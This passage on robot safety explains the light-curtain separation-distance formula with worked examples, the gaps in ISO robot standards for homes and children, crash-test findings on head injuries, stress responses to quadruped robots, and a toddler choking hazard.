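K is the person's assumed speed, 1.6 metres per second for walking or 2 for a reaching arm. T is the time the whole system needs to stop, and C allows for how far a body part can pass through the beams before they detect it.

If C is 0.13 metres, a machine that stops in 0.3 seconds needs 0.61 metres, and one that takes a second needs 1.73 metres. If the robot also walks towards the curtain at 0.5 metres per second throughout that second, it needs 2.23 metres. But a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance and on where it is in its stride. The study therefore used the longest time measured, limited where and how fast the robot could walk, and did not claim a certified safety level for the complete robot.

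ISO 10218-2 doesn't fill this gap because it covers industrial robots and excludes hazards from the movement of a mobile platform that carries one. It also excludes household products, healthcare and service robots that the public can approach. Its rules assume that the people nearby are working adults. ISO 13482, a separate standard from 2014, covers non-medical personal care robots.

Limits designed around workers may not protect children. A robot arm level with an adult's hip may be level with a child's head, where the same contact could do much more harm. Hamad and colleagues describe crash tests that used dummies to examine the risks that service robots and personal mobility devices pose to adults and children. The tests predicted severe head injuries when people fell to the ground after the first impact. A limit on force at the point of contact would not account for injuries from the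 fall, although a lower speed or softer surface could reduce the risk.

People may also find a walking robot stressful even when it doesn't touch them. *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots* (2024) reports the heart activity and skin conductance of people sharing a space with two kinds of four-legged robot. Participants showed more stress during encounters than at rest, and more with several robots than with one. The study didn't measure flinching, so it can't supply the startle rates needed to set a speed limit.

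Many dangers in a home have little to do with speed, distance or force. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. Even if the robot moves slowly, grips gently and doesn't startle the child, the child could choke.
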